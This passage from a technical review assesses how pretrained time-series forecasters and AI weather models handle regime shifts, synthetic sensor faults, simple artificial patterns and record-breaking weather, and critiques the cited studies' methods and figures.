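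A longer context would test this explanation, but Bishi and colleagues tried only shorter ones. With 48 hours of context, weekend MAE rose by about 3% for Chronos-2 and fell by about 3% for TimesFM. With 24 hours, it rose to 29.76 for Chronos-2 and 33.15 for TimesFM, and weekday errors more than doubled. None of these contexts includes an earlier Saturday that the model could copy when forecasting a Saturday. A full week takes 672 readings, and Chronos-2 accepts 8,192, or 85 days of San Diego data, according to the technical report that introduces the model (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2025).

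The model could also receive the day of the week directly. Chronos-2's built-in time input gives only each reading's position relative to the start of the forecast, but the model accepts additional series whose future values are known, such as a weekend indicator. TimesFM 2.5 forecasts from the history of only one series. Its successor, which *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) announced in August, handles several series together. An indicator would be most useful with a context long enough to include earlier weekends, because a zero-shot model must infer from the context how much weekends change traffic on that road.

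*Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues, 2026), a broader comparison that used a full week of context, ranked Chronos-2 first on nine of ten transport datasets. For speeds an hour ahead on PEMS-BAY, Chronos-2 had an MAE of 1.95 mph, against 2.07 for DCRNN, a graph network trained on that dataset, and 2.58 for a historical average. On METR-LA, the exception, its MAE was 4.72, against 3.60 for DCRNN and 4.19 for the historical average. The comparison does not include San Diego or score weekends separately, so it does not settle the question of context length.

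Some of its results are also hard to believe. For the occupancy of electric-vehicle chargers, Chronos-2's error was the same 12 hours ahead as 3 hours ahead, while the error of TimeXer, the best of the trained networks, rose by 27%. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues used a mode in which Chronos-2 shares information among all series in a batch, and they moved the forecast window forward one step at a time. If a batch contained overlapping windows from the same charger, some contexts included the values that other windows had to forecast. The paper describes no step to prevent this. On PEMS-BAY and METR-LA, the error rises with the horizon as expected, so those results look more trustworthy.

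### Attempts to repair the weekend forecasts

Bishi and colleagues tried several ways to improve forecasts for San Diego weekends. Most used Graph WaveNet and DCRNN, which are small enough to retrain on chosen parts of the data. The table lists each method's weekend MAE, in vehicles per 15 minutes, from best to worst.

| Model | Treatment | Weekend MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on a small random sample of all days | 15.35 |
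| Graph WaveNet | Trained on weekends only | 15.60 |
| Router | Switches to the historical average on weekends | 21.57 |
| TimesFM | None | 23.82 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on all weekdays | 24.67 |
| Chronos-2 | None | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 | Self-supervised adapter | 27.80 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on weekdays, normalizing each window | 27.85 |
| DCRNN | Trained on all weekdays | 28.96 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on a small sample of weekdays | 29.27 |

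The two small samples give the cleanest comparison because both have as many windows as the weekend training set, but only one includes weekends. The network trained on the sample with weekends had an MAE of 15.35, while the network trained on the sample without them had an MAE of 29.27. More weekday data helped somewhat, but training on every available weekday still gave a much higher error than training on the small sample with weekends. Most of the accuracy loss therefore comes from the absence of weekends in the training data, with little due to a shortage of data.

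Bishi and colleagues used the adapter to test whether a frozen model could adjust without any weekend examples. The adapter adds a few quickly changing weights to Chronos-2 and updates them with one gradient step on each context window, using no future values. The researchers trained the initial values of these weights on weekdays. The adapter cut pinball loss by 13.1% on weekday validation data but raised it by 8.3% on weekends, where MAE also rose from 26.14 to 27.80 and error increased at every horizon. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that it would reduce the weekend degradation by at least 10%. The failure may be due to missing information in the context, since a gradient step on five working days can only fit the model more closely to working days.

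Normalizing each window in Graph WaveNet is another example of how looking only at degradation can mislead. It narrowed the gap between weekday and weekend error from 43% to 26%, but raised the weekend error.

The router avoids the problem by using the timestamp. For each regime, it selects whichever of Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average had the lowest error on validation data. It chose Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. Over the whole test period, its MAE was 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone and 18.50 for a Graph WaveNet trained on all days. The method takes little compute, but it needs past data from every regime, and it improves weekend forecasts only by replacing the neural models with the historical average. Treating Saturday and Sunday as separate regimes might help further, because TimesFM's Sunday error works out to about 19.8,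 below the historical average's error for the whole weekend.

Together these tests suggest that the models lose accuracy because they lack exposure to the regime. A graph network can learn weekend patterns only from its training data, while a pretrained forecaster can also get them from its context. The retraining results are direct evidence for Graph WaveNet and DCRNN, but the evidence for Chronos-2 and TimesFM is indirect and comes from comparing Saturday with Sunday. Pretraining still had some value. In four of the five settings where Bishi and colleagues could compare them, the frozen pretrained models had lower errors than graph networks trained without the tested regime.

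### Between free flow and congestion

A timestamp shows whether it is the weekend, but not when motorway traffic becomes congested. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three older pretrained forecasters on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY and scored each traffic regime separately. (They are not the team behind the city traffic benchmark.) Each model received 14 hours of history. Chronos-T5 and Moirai 1.1 each generated 100 possible futures, while Chronos-Bolt produced quantiles.

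Wang and colleagues selected the 50 detectors with the most congestion, measured by how often they recorded less than 25 mph in the training data. They drew three random groups of 30 from these and used 50 test windows for each group. They called a forecast period free flow if every reading was above 55 mph, congested if every reading was below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise.

They also built a lookup-table baseline. It takes a detector's current speed, finds the moments in the training data with a similar speed, and draws 100 samples from the speeds that followed. The next table gives results for forecasts one hour ahead. Coverage is the share of actual speeds that fell inside the 90% prediction interval, so it should be 90%.

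| Method | PEMS-BAY, all | PEMS-BAY, transitions | Coverage in transitions | METR-LA, all | METR-LA, transitions | Coverage in transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 3.11 | 11.05 | 81.7% | 12.90 | 9.47 | 81.6% |
| Chronos-T5 | 3.07 | 11.04 | 65.0% | 5.77 | 9.83 | 68.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.04 | 11.11 | 54.9% | 6.20 | 9.99 | 68.6% |
| Moirai 1.1 | 3.09 | 11.33 | 71.6% | 5.84 | 9.72 | 80.3% |

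On PEMS-BAY, the average error was about 3 mph, but the error in transitions was about 11 mph. The average was much lower because free flow makes up most of the sample. Interval coverage was close to 90% in free flow, but in transitions it fell to 55% for Chronos-Bolt. Overall coverage can look acceptable despite such a drop. In tests by Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues, Chronos-2's 80% intervals contained 77.9% of the speeds on PEMS-BAY and 71.5% on METR-LA.

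Wang and colleagues describe the lookup table as far less accurate overall than the pretrained models, but this is true only on METR-LA. On PEMS-BAY the difference is at most 0.07 mph. The METR-LA figures may also be distorted because the dataset records missing readings as zero. Bishi and colleagues exclude these zeros, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so. If they kept the zeros, a broken detector would count as heavily congested, and choosing the detectors with the most low readings would favor broken ones. The PEMS-BAY results are therefore safer to rely on.

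### Unpredictable speeds and poor intervals

The high error in transitions and the low coverage need different explanations. Suppose traffic on a road is close to breakdown, and the speed in an hour is equally likely to be 65 mph or 15 mph. A forecast of 40 mph will be wrong by 25 mph either way, and any other forecast between 15 and 65 mph has the same average error. No model can do better without more information, so a large MAE in this case isn't evidence of a bad model.

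When traffic could be either congested or free-flowing, a prediction interval can still be right if it contains both likely speeds, as an interval from 15 to 65 mph might. A model whose forecast distribution has a single peak at 40 mph might give an interval from 25 to 55 mph, which contains neither. Wang and colleagues found that historical speeds at individual detectors had two peaks, near 18 and 65 mph, while the models produced intervals centered between them.

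The lookup table's error in transitions was about the same as that of the pretrained models, so 14 hours of history improved the forecasts very little over the current speed alone. But the table's intervals, based only on past frequencies, covered 82% of the outcomes, so the models' low coverage was partly avoidable. It is less clear whether their point forecasts could also be improved, because a queue downstream may be an early sign of a breakdown, and none of these methods received readings from neighboring detectors.

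The 90% target is too strict for transitions, however, because Wang and colleagues assigned the regimes after seeing the outcome, and even a perfect forecaster can fall short of 90% in a group defined that way. Suppose that traffic at 60 mph keeps flowing in 92% of cases and breaks down in the other 8%. An interval that covers only free-flow speeds meets the target overall, but its coverage is zero in the transition group, which contains every breakdown. The lookup table's 82% is a fairer standard. Chronos-Bolt's shortfall on PEMS-BAY is then 27 percentage points instead of 35, and Moirai's shortfall on METR-LA almost disappears.

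Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is the shape of the forecasts, which wider intervals cannot fix. They tried adaptive conformal inference, which widens the intervals after recent misses. It raised transition coverage on PEMS-BAY by about one point at most, and by less than three points when it tracked each regime separately. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the basic version responds to coverage over all traffic, which was mostly satisfactory, and the separate version had only 50 windows in which to adjust. A wide enough interval would also cover both peaks whatever the shape of the forecast.

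Their own remedy replaces 10% to 50% of a model's samples with draws from the lookup table, in proportion to the historical probability of a regime change. On PEMS-BAY, this raised Chronos-Bolt's transition coverage from 54.9% to 71.2% and Moirai's from 71.6% to 74.2%. The intervals also became 50% to 80% wider, so the shape of the forecast distribution does not account for the whole gain. Like the router, the remedy needs local history, and a city with enough of it could also train its own model.

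### What out-of-distribution means for a pretrained forecaster

Weekends and traffic jams are ordinary events, and a large training collection probably contains many of both, so it is unclear whether these tests are out-of-distribution. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) point out that when training data is this large and varied, it is unclear what the training distribution is or what would count as a shift away from it.

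Bishi and colleagues write that the training data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM are not public, so nobody can check directly whether the models had met these roads before. In fact the developers have disclosed quite a lot:

- Ansari and colleagues list the real datasets used for Chronos-2. They include hourly and daily traffic from LargeST for 2017, the statewide collection from which the San Diego data come. PEMS-BAY is not on the list.
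- Google Research names the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection in its model card for TimesFM 2.5. LargeST is part of that collection, according to *GIFT-Eval* (2024), the paper that introduced it. *EIDOS* (2026), which presents another forecaster trained on the collection, lists LargeST at five-minute intervals for every year from 2017 to 2021, along with PEMS-BAY.

TimesFM had therefore probably trained on the San Diego test period itself, and Chronos-2 on hourly traffic from the same network, so neither the roads nor the weekends were new to them. If their training did include San Diego Saturdays, it did not prevent the loss of accuracy, which supports the view that the context lacked the information they needed. TimesFM may have lost less accuracy on Saturdays because it had trained on more of this traffic, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

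Bishi and colleagues argue that comparing two regimes within one dataset reduces the problem of memorization, because a model that has memorized the data would do better on both. This is reasonable but not certain, since weekdays make up five-sevenths of the data and a model might remember them better than Saturdays. That would inflate the measured degradation.

For a pretrained forecaster, asking whether the context resembles the period to be forecast is often more useful than asking what the training data contained. An operator can answer the first question without knowing the training data, and in San Diego the answer differs between Saturday and Sunday. The training data still matters for judging how well a score will carry over to a new city. *When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of how well pretrained models predict the timing of rare events such as sales, accounts for partial disclosure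 by labeling each pair of model and dataset as disclosed overlap, disclosed exclusion or unknown. For New York taxi data, nine of its 12 models have a disclosed overlap, one has a disclosed exclusion, and two are unknown.

The study then compares pretrained networks with copies whose weights are random, using a score on which random guessing gets 0 and a perfect ranking of the days or hours gets 1. Pretraining raised the score by a median of 0.035 on datasets that the developers say overlap with the pretraining data, and by 0.019 on datasets they say they excluded. Prior exposure to the data may explain some of that difference, but the two groups contain mostly different datasets, and some series from the excluded datasets could still have entered the pretraining data through other sources.

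## Pretrained forecasters under synthetic faults and simple test patterns

Researchers who build an artificial shift know what changed and by how much, which they rarely know for real traffic. In TS-Fault, three pretrained forecasters had errors 366 to 555 times as high on corrupted inputs as on clean ones, the highest ratios among 21 models. But much of that rise also occurs in a forecast that repeats the last reading, so it is weak evidence about pretraining. Tests on simple artificial patterns found narrower failures. In the clearest one, the models made almost no use of a second series that contained the exact future values of the first.

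### What an artificial shift controls

With an artificial shift, researchers can change only one property of a series, whereas a natural shift, such as the change from weekday to weekend, alters many at once. They can also repeat the test with shifts of different sizes and generate series that could not have been in any model's training data.

This protection against memorization is complete only if the whole series is new. In TS-Fault, Zhao and colleagues (not the team behind ShifTS) corrupt context windows from public datasets but leave the horizons unchanged. A model that had memorized those datasets would still have an advantage, because they contain the correct answers. This possible advantage makes the pretrained forecasters' poor results harder to dismiss.

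### Four kinds of fault

The TS-Fault generator first looks for the part of the context that matters most to a forecast. It favors stretches near a change of pattern, near a peak or trough, with large fluctuations, or whose removal alters a reference model's forecast the most. It then inserts one of four faults:

- A shock with distorted timing. The generator adds a spike, burst or brief shift of shape b and size α, so that x̃(t) = x(t) + α b(t). It then moves, stretches or warps that stretch in time.
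- A broken dependency. The generator picks variables that normally move together and adds a common event u to them, but with the wrong strength g′ and delay τ′ for each variable j: x̃ⱼ(t) = xⱼ(t) + g′ⱼ u(t − τ′ⱼ). Each series still looks plausible by itself.
- A false regime with missing data. From a chosen moment, the generator changes the slope, level, cycle and noise to make a new series z̄. It blends this in as z(t) = (1 − ω(t)) x(t) + ω(t) z̄(t), where ω rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and deletes blocks of readings, mostly around the switch.
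- A cascade. One sensor drifts, saturates, sticks or rounds too coarsely. Its error e spreads to related variables with a gain γ, a delay Δ and a fading effect k, which adds γ Σ k(ℓ) e(t − Δ − ℓ) to each. Readings also go missing where this added error is large.

Zhao and colleagues applied each fault at five levels of severity to the four ETT datasets, Electricity and Weather. Each of the 120 combinations has 20 pairs of clean and corrupted windows, with 336 past readings and 96 to forecast. The researchers tested four statistical methods, 14 models trained on each dataset and three zero-shot pretrained forecasters. Their robustness ratio, which they average over the six datasets, is

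r = MSE on corrupted contexts ÷ MSE on clean contexts

### Results for the 21 models

The table shows eight of the models. Electricity has by far the highest ratios, so the last column averages the published ratios for the other five datasets.

| Model | Clean MSE | Corrupted MSE | Rise | Ratio | Ratio without Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 162.2 | 555 | 248 |
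| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 165.0 | 512 | 231 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 152.4 | 366 | 188 |
| TimeXer | 0.537 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 301 | 139 |
| Repeat last reading | 1.238 | 129.5 | 128.3 | 106 | 110 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 55 | 58 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.1 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.0 |

The three pretrained forecasters had the highest ratios and the largest absolute rises, whether or not Electricity was included. Zhao and colleagues also describe them as the most accurate on clean data, but only TimesFM ranked near the top, second to N-BEATS. Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th.

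False regimes and cascades caused nearly all the accuracy loss. Under shocks and broken dependencies, no model's median degradation exceeded 18%. Under false regimes, median degradation was about 87,000% for TimesFM, 69,000% for Chronos and 46,000% for Moirai. TimeXer had the highest median of the 18 models without pretraining, at about 40,000%. Error rose at least tenfold in 884 cases, 537 under false regimes and 347 under cascades.

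Zhao and colleagues report that models with lower clean error tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.544). They rank robustness by each model's median degradation over all four faults. Half of the combinations involve the two mild faults, so the median falls near the border between mild and severe results and hardly reflects the severe ones. By this ranking, repeating the last reading is the fourth most robust method, although its error rose about 100-fold. The results for individual faults are more useful. Under false regimes and cascades, a model's rank on clean data had almost no relation to its rank on corrupted data (correlations of 0.03 and 0.06), so clean error is a poor guide to choosing a model for those conditions.

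### Why the ratios are so large

Repeating the last reading requires no training, but the MSE of this forecast rose by 128, about four-fifths as much as TimesFM's. When a corrupted context ends at a false level, any forecast that starts from that level will be far off.

If a fault adds b to every reading in the context, the forecast of a model with instance normalization also moves by b. If the model's clean errors average zero, its MSE rises by b². Suppose the series has a standard deviation of 1 and the clean MSE is 0.5. A fault of 1 then triples the MSE, and a fault of 10 multiplies it by 201.

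The ratio therefore depends heavily on the size chosen for the fault. A low clean error also inflates it. On Electricity, TimesFM's corrupted error was only 25% higher than that of repeating the last reading, but its ratio was 2,090, compared with 85 for repeating the last reading, because its clean error was about 20 times lower. The faults were also very large. The clean errors suggest that the data have a standard deviation of about 1, so an MSE of 129.5 would mean a typical error of 11 standard deviations. A simple range check would catch many of the faulty readings before they reached a forecaster.

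*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) used much smaller faults than TS-Fault, such as a drift of at most 0.75 standard deviations. It applied eight faults to seven models and reported each model's ratio under its worst fault. Chronos-2 had a ratio of 1.45 on ETTh1, compared with 371 for the original Chronos on the same dataset in TS-Fault. The two studies used different versions of the model, but the size of the faults is the more likely reason for the gap.

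Even with these smaller faults, Chronos-2 had the highest ratio on ETTh1 and on Traffic (1.91), both times when sensors stuck at one value. It had the second-lowest ratios on air-quality and wind-turbine data, 1.23 and 1.16, but on clean data there it was no more accurate than repeating the last reading. GRU had the lowest ratio on ETTh1, 1.06, but its clean error was so much higher than Chronos-2's that their errors under the worst fault were almost equal, at about 0.71 and 0.72.

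### Learned expectations as an explanation

Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained forecasters have learned strong biases toward regular cycles, smoothness and variables that move together. In their account, these biases help on clean data, but the models cannot recover when a fault breaks the pattern. They call this mechanism "plausible", but none of their experiments isolates it. A strong bias toward continuing the old cycle and level should help under a false regime, because both do continue in the horizon. The models seem more likely to have failed because they put too much weight on the latest readings. Learned biases might still explain why the pretrained forecasters did worse than repeating the last reading, for example if they extended a false trend. Comparing one architecture with and without pretraining on the same faults would test whether pretraining contributes to the errors.

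The stability of GRU and LSTM probably comes from their recurrent layers, which pass only values between −1 and 1 to the output layer, however extreme the input is. This limits how far their forecasts can move, which protects them from a false level without requiring them to recognize a fault.

Windmann and colleagues tested the effect of normalization more directly by adding RevIN to four architectures. On average, this raised both the ratio and the error under the worst fault, on all four datasets and in all three training runs. A lasting fault changes the mean and standard deviation of the context, and RevIN then uses those wrong values to rescale the forecast. Windmann and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for the increases but note that their comparison does not isolate it.

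*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on smoothness. It compares versions of Chronos-Bolt that read the series in patches (blocks) of either one or 16 values. On a signal that combined a slow and a fast oscillation, the version with 16-value patches largely missed the fast one. The architecture, as well as the training data, can therefore bias a model toward smooth forecasts. The experiment did not involve faults like those in TS-Fault, so it does not show that smoothness caused the failures there.

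### Corrupted input and a changed world

Zhao and colleagues call false regimes and cascades "mechanism-level" faults, but these faults change only the model's input. Suppose a meter that normally shows 50 GW suddenly shows 80 GW. The right forecast is still about 50 GW if the meter has failed, but about 80 GW if demand has really risen. The context window is identical in both cases, so no model can distinguish them from the context alone.

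TS-Fault includes only the failed meter, so a pretrained forecaster that follows a new level does badly on it, though following the level may be right when the change is real. The models it favors barely respond to a new level and would do badly in a real lockdown. The results are therefore relevant to sensor failures but provide little evidence about the shifts in demand, traffic or patients in the earlier cases.

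*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) tests the opposite case, a real change. Encoding the time of the change in the input positions improved a pretrained model's forecasts of infectious disease and financial data without retraining. An operator needs to know the cause of a change as well as its date, because the newest readings are the most useful after a real change and the older ones are the most useful under a false regime.

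Pretrained forecasters can also fail when real data changes regime, as Wang and colleagues found when traffic switched between free flow and congestion. But some of that error was unavoidable, and unavoidable error is hard to rule out with real data.

### Series generated from known equations

Jander and colleagues generated series from six equations and changed one parameter at a time, using the same 50 sequences of random noise for every value. They gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 a context of 200 steps and had each model forecast the next 200. They measured whether the forecast kept a property of the context, such as its slope or wavelength, rather than forecast error.

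| Series | What changes | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Drift, −0.05 to 0.05 | Keeps the drift | Too little drift |
| y(t) = β y(t−1) + noise | β, −0.5 to 0.98 | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |
| Sine wave | Wavelength, 5 to 100 steps | Correct | Correct |
| Slope that switches between +1 and −1 | Steps between switches, 5 to 100 | Fails from 50 | Fails from 25 |
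| Steady rise with a reset to 0 at a threshold | Threshold, 5 to 100 | Mostly keeps the pattern | Smooths from 25, loses it from 50 |
| Random path whose moves tend to continue or reverse | Strength of that tendency | Too smooth | Too smooth |

Jander and colleagues conclude from the forecasts being smoother than the series that both models overestimate persistence. However, a good forecast of a random series should be smooth, since the average of many possible futures varies less than any one of them. With β = 0.3, the best forecast is 0.3 times the last value at the first step, 0.09 times at the second, and less than 0.01 times at the fourth, so a nearly flat line is close to correct. To show a bias, they would have to compare the models' forecasts with the best possible forecast.

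TimesFM's weak drift may also be reasonable. When the drift is 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, estimating the drift from 200 steps gives an expected squared error of about 1/200, or 0.005, while assuming no drift gives a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025.

The failures on switching slopes are more convincing, because the noise is small and the switches come at fixed intervals. Chronos-2 reproduced switches every 25 steps but not every 50. Jander and colleagues could not tell whether it failed because the intervals were longer or because few switches were visible. A switch every 50 steps makes a cycle of 100 steps, and both models continued a sine wave with the same period. Two visible cycles were therefore enough for a smooth wave but not for one with sharp corners.

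Part of the threshold result has a simpler explanation. The series rises by about 0.24 per step, so starting from 0 it reaches about 48 after 200 steps. With a threshold of 50 or more, the context contains no reset, so no model could use it to predict one.

Jander and colleagues suggest that the models do well on trends and cycles because these dominate their training data, but did not retrain either model to test this.

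### Simple patterns and leading indicators

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce SimpleTimeBench in *Foundations without Fundamentals*. It contains 28 kinds of artificial series, from straight lines to random noise. The researchers gave Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto 208 steps of context and had them forecast the next 48. They report that the models pull forecasts toward the historical mean, underestimate exponential growth and fail to use informative related series.

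Chronos-2 forecast several simple patterns well. On straight lines, its MAE was 1% of the MAE from always predicting the historical mean, and on sawtooth waves it was 3%. The ratio was 24% on exponential growth, which is poor for a noiseless curve, and 106% on waves with a steadily changing frequency.

The measure of pull toward the mean counts how often a forecast falls on the mean's side of the true value, regardless of the size of the error. On straight lines, Chronos-2's forecasts fell on that side 98% of the time, although the errors were tiny. The measure therefore exaggerates the practical importance of this bias.

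The failure with related series is harder to explain away. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the models a second series identical to the target but 48 steps ahead, so its last 48 values were the ones to forecast. On random walks, copying those values would have reduced the error to zero, but Chronos-2's error fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last reading. The model used the target's future values almost perfectly when they were supplied as a known future input, so it could copy aligned values but did not detect the delay between the two series.

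The researchers then fine-tuned Chronos-2 to find out whether it could learn what it had missed:

- Training on exponential curves alone improved forecasts of those curves by more than 50% on three measures, so input normalization does not make such growth impossible to learn.
- Training on random series with leading indicators cut the median relative error by about 25%. On random walks it was still 0.77 times that of repeating the last reading, far from the zero that copying would achieve.
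- Training on all the patterns together cut the median relative error by only 1.4%, with almost no benefit from leading indicators.

In the leading-indicator experiment, forecasts of some patterns got worse. Relative error rose by 14% on Cauchy noise, which has extreme outliers, and by 3% on series with sudden impulses. Percentage error can be misleading because it becomes huge when the true values are close to zero. On normally distributed noise, it rose more than fourfold while relative error fell by 28%.

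Ghoroghchian and colleagues infer that the architecture cannot hold all these patterns at once. Results from one fine-tuning recipe are weak evidence for such a limit, and they acknowledge that longer training or other settings might help.

A river test shows that the problem also occurs in real data. Water takes about 14 hours to travel between two gauges on the Delaware River, so the upstream gauge gives advance notice of the flow downstream. Adding the upstream readings cut DLinear's MASE from 8.82 to 6.69, but Chronos-2's only from 7.16 to 6.74. This is evidence that Chronos-2 does not make full use of the upstream readings. It is not evidence that Chronos-2 forecasts rivers badly, because its final error was almost the same as that of DLinear, which had the advantage of training on that river, where it could learn the delay.

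Noiseless exponentials and perfect leading indicators are rare in practice, so failures on them do not predict average accuracy. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that pretrained forecasters consistently matched or beat traditional methods on ordinary data, with the largest gains on seasonal series. Some pretrained forecasters have also done well when their live forecasts were scored. Simple tests are more useful for finding a specific weakness, such as a failure to use readings from an upstream gauge, than for ranking models.

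### Scenario-based stress tests

Three of the TS-Fault researchers make a general case for artificial tests in the position paper *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026). They argue that random noise cannot represent events such as the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when record heating demand coincided with frozen power plants and linked sensor failures. They want every test case to describe the event, the rule that generated it and its severity, so that operators learn the conditions under which a model fails.

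The position paper addresses the objection that invented events are less realistic than historical ones. It argues that disasters are too rare to test models thoroughly, and that a test's structure matters more than its origin. Developers of self-driving cars already use generated scenarios for this reason. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a fault with a realistic structure can still have an unrealistic size, and the ratios in TS-Fault depend on that size. The paper lists calibrating severity against documented failures as an open problem.

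It also recommends varying changes in the process separately from faults in the observations. TS-Fault only partly separates them, because its false regimes combine a new pattern with missing readings under a single severity level. The framework also allows the horizon to change, while TS-Fault always keeps it clean. A benchmark could apply each new regime once to the context alone and once to both context and horizon. To do well on both versions, a forecaster would need information from outside the series, such as a second sensor or a maintenance log.

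## Weather models on record heat and severe cyclones

Record heat and severe cyclones can test how forecasters handle real weather more extreme than anything in their training data. An AI weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones could not forecast the strongest ones, but it did much better when its training data included strong cyclones from another ocean. A large study found that several AI models forecast record heat, cold and wind less accurately than the leading physics-based model. Newer AI models that forecast probabilities have since outperformed the physics-based ensemble on record heat over land, although the result depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are checked against.

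### Reanalysis and records

Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere, while AI weather models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model, which fills in where observations are missing. ERA5 covers the globe in grid cells roughly 30 km wide.

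FourCastNet, one of the first such models, learns a function M with parameters θ:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, which consists of 20 variables at every grid point. For a five-day forecast, the model applies M 20 times, first to an initial state and then to each successive output. The initial state usually still comes from a physics-based system.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, define a record for each grid cell s and calendar month m. (They are not the team behind the glucose study.) For heat, it is

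r(s, m) = the highest temperature in cell s in month m from 1979 to 2017

A later temperature above r(s, m) exceeds every training temperature for that place and month. A global model may still have trained on similar temperatures, because a record for January can be ordinary in May, or in January somewhere warmer. A record is a covariate shift because the physics has not changed.

### Training without strong cyclones

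Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet can infer the behavior of very strong cyclones from weaker ones. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so the researchers deleted all training samples in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data from 1979 to 2015, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. In two further training sets, they deleted such samples for one ocean basin only.

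Five networks were trained on each training set and tested on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states per storm. Category 5 here means a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours.

| Missing from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random samples without strong cyclones | About the same |
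| Strong cyclones throughout the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full data showed Lee reaching Category 5, but about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days.

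The same networks also predicted weakening when the starting state already contained a storm stronger than any tropical storm in their training data. Their forecasts seemed to shift the storm's strength back toward the range in that data. But they were about as accurate as the other networks on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

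The training data still included storms outside the tropics, whose pressure often falls below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water. The relation between pressure and wind also differs. Training on similarly low pressures was therefore not enough, and the networks needed examples of storms that work in the same way.

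Strong cyclones in another basin provided such examples. For three of 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as those trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss of accuracy may come from training on fewer strong storms. This is more plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounts for about half of the deleted cyclones, than for the North Atlantic, with about 9%.

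Adding physical constraints might not help. In a real cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of rotation. Within about 200 km of the center, neither the networks trained on the full data nor those trained without strong cyclones reproduced this balance. The networks trained on the full data still forecast the storms fairly well, so the lack of training examples explains the other networks' failure better than the lack of balance does.

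Sun and colleagues tested one early model and one kind of event. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a different result for a rainfall generator, which produced storms beyond the boundary of its training data even though its developers had withheld 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. That task was easier in one respect, because the developers specified that the generator should produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the starting state.

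### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, describe a second study led by Sun, on the 2024 rain in Dubai. The rainfall was about twice the heaviest for the region in the training data, but two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead.

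Sun's team attributes this to the model having trained on similar events in other parts of the world, and calls the effect translocation. It differs from extrapolation, which would mean forecasting an event stronger than any of its kind in the whole training set. The one-basin results are consistent with this explanation. Translocation also gives a global model an advantage over the networks trained on one valley of the Duffing system, because data from that valley provably could not determine what happens in the other.

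Dubai's rain was a local record, but it may not have tested extrapolation, because GraphCast may have learned from similar events in other regions. The same may be true of many other records. The explanation for Dubai would be stronger if GraphCast missed the rain after being retrained without those similar events. Translocation also does not guarantee that a model predicts the right amount of rain. When rain in Henan, China, broke the national hourly record in July 2021, GraphCast placed the rain better than ECMWF's physics-based model but underestimated the total, even in forecasts that started as the event began.

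### Records in 2018 and 2020

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, first released in 2025, Zhang and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of numerical and AI forecasts on such records. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, counting each grid cell and time separately. With 244,450 cells and two readings a day, heat records made up about 0.09% of the cases, so they hardly affect a score averaged over all cases.

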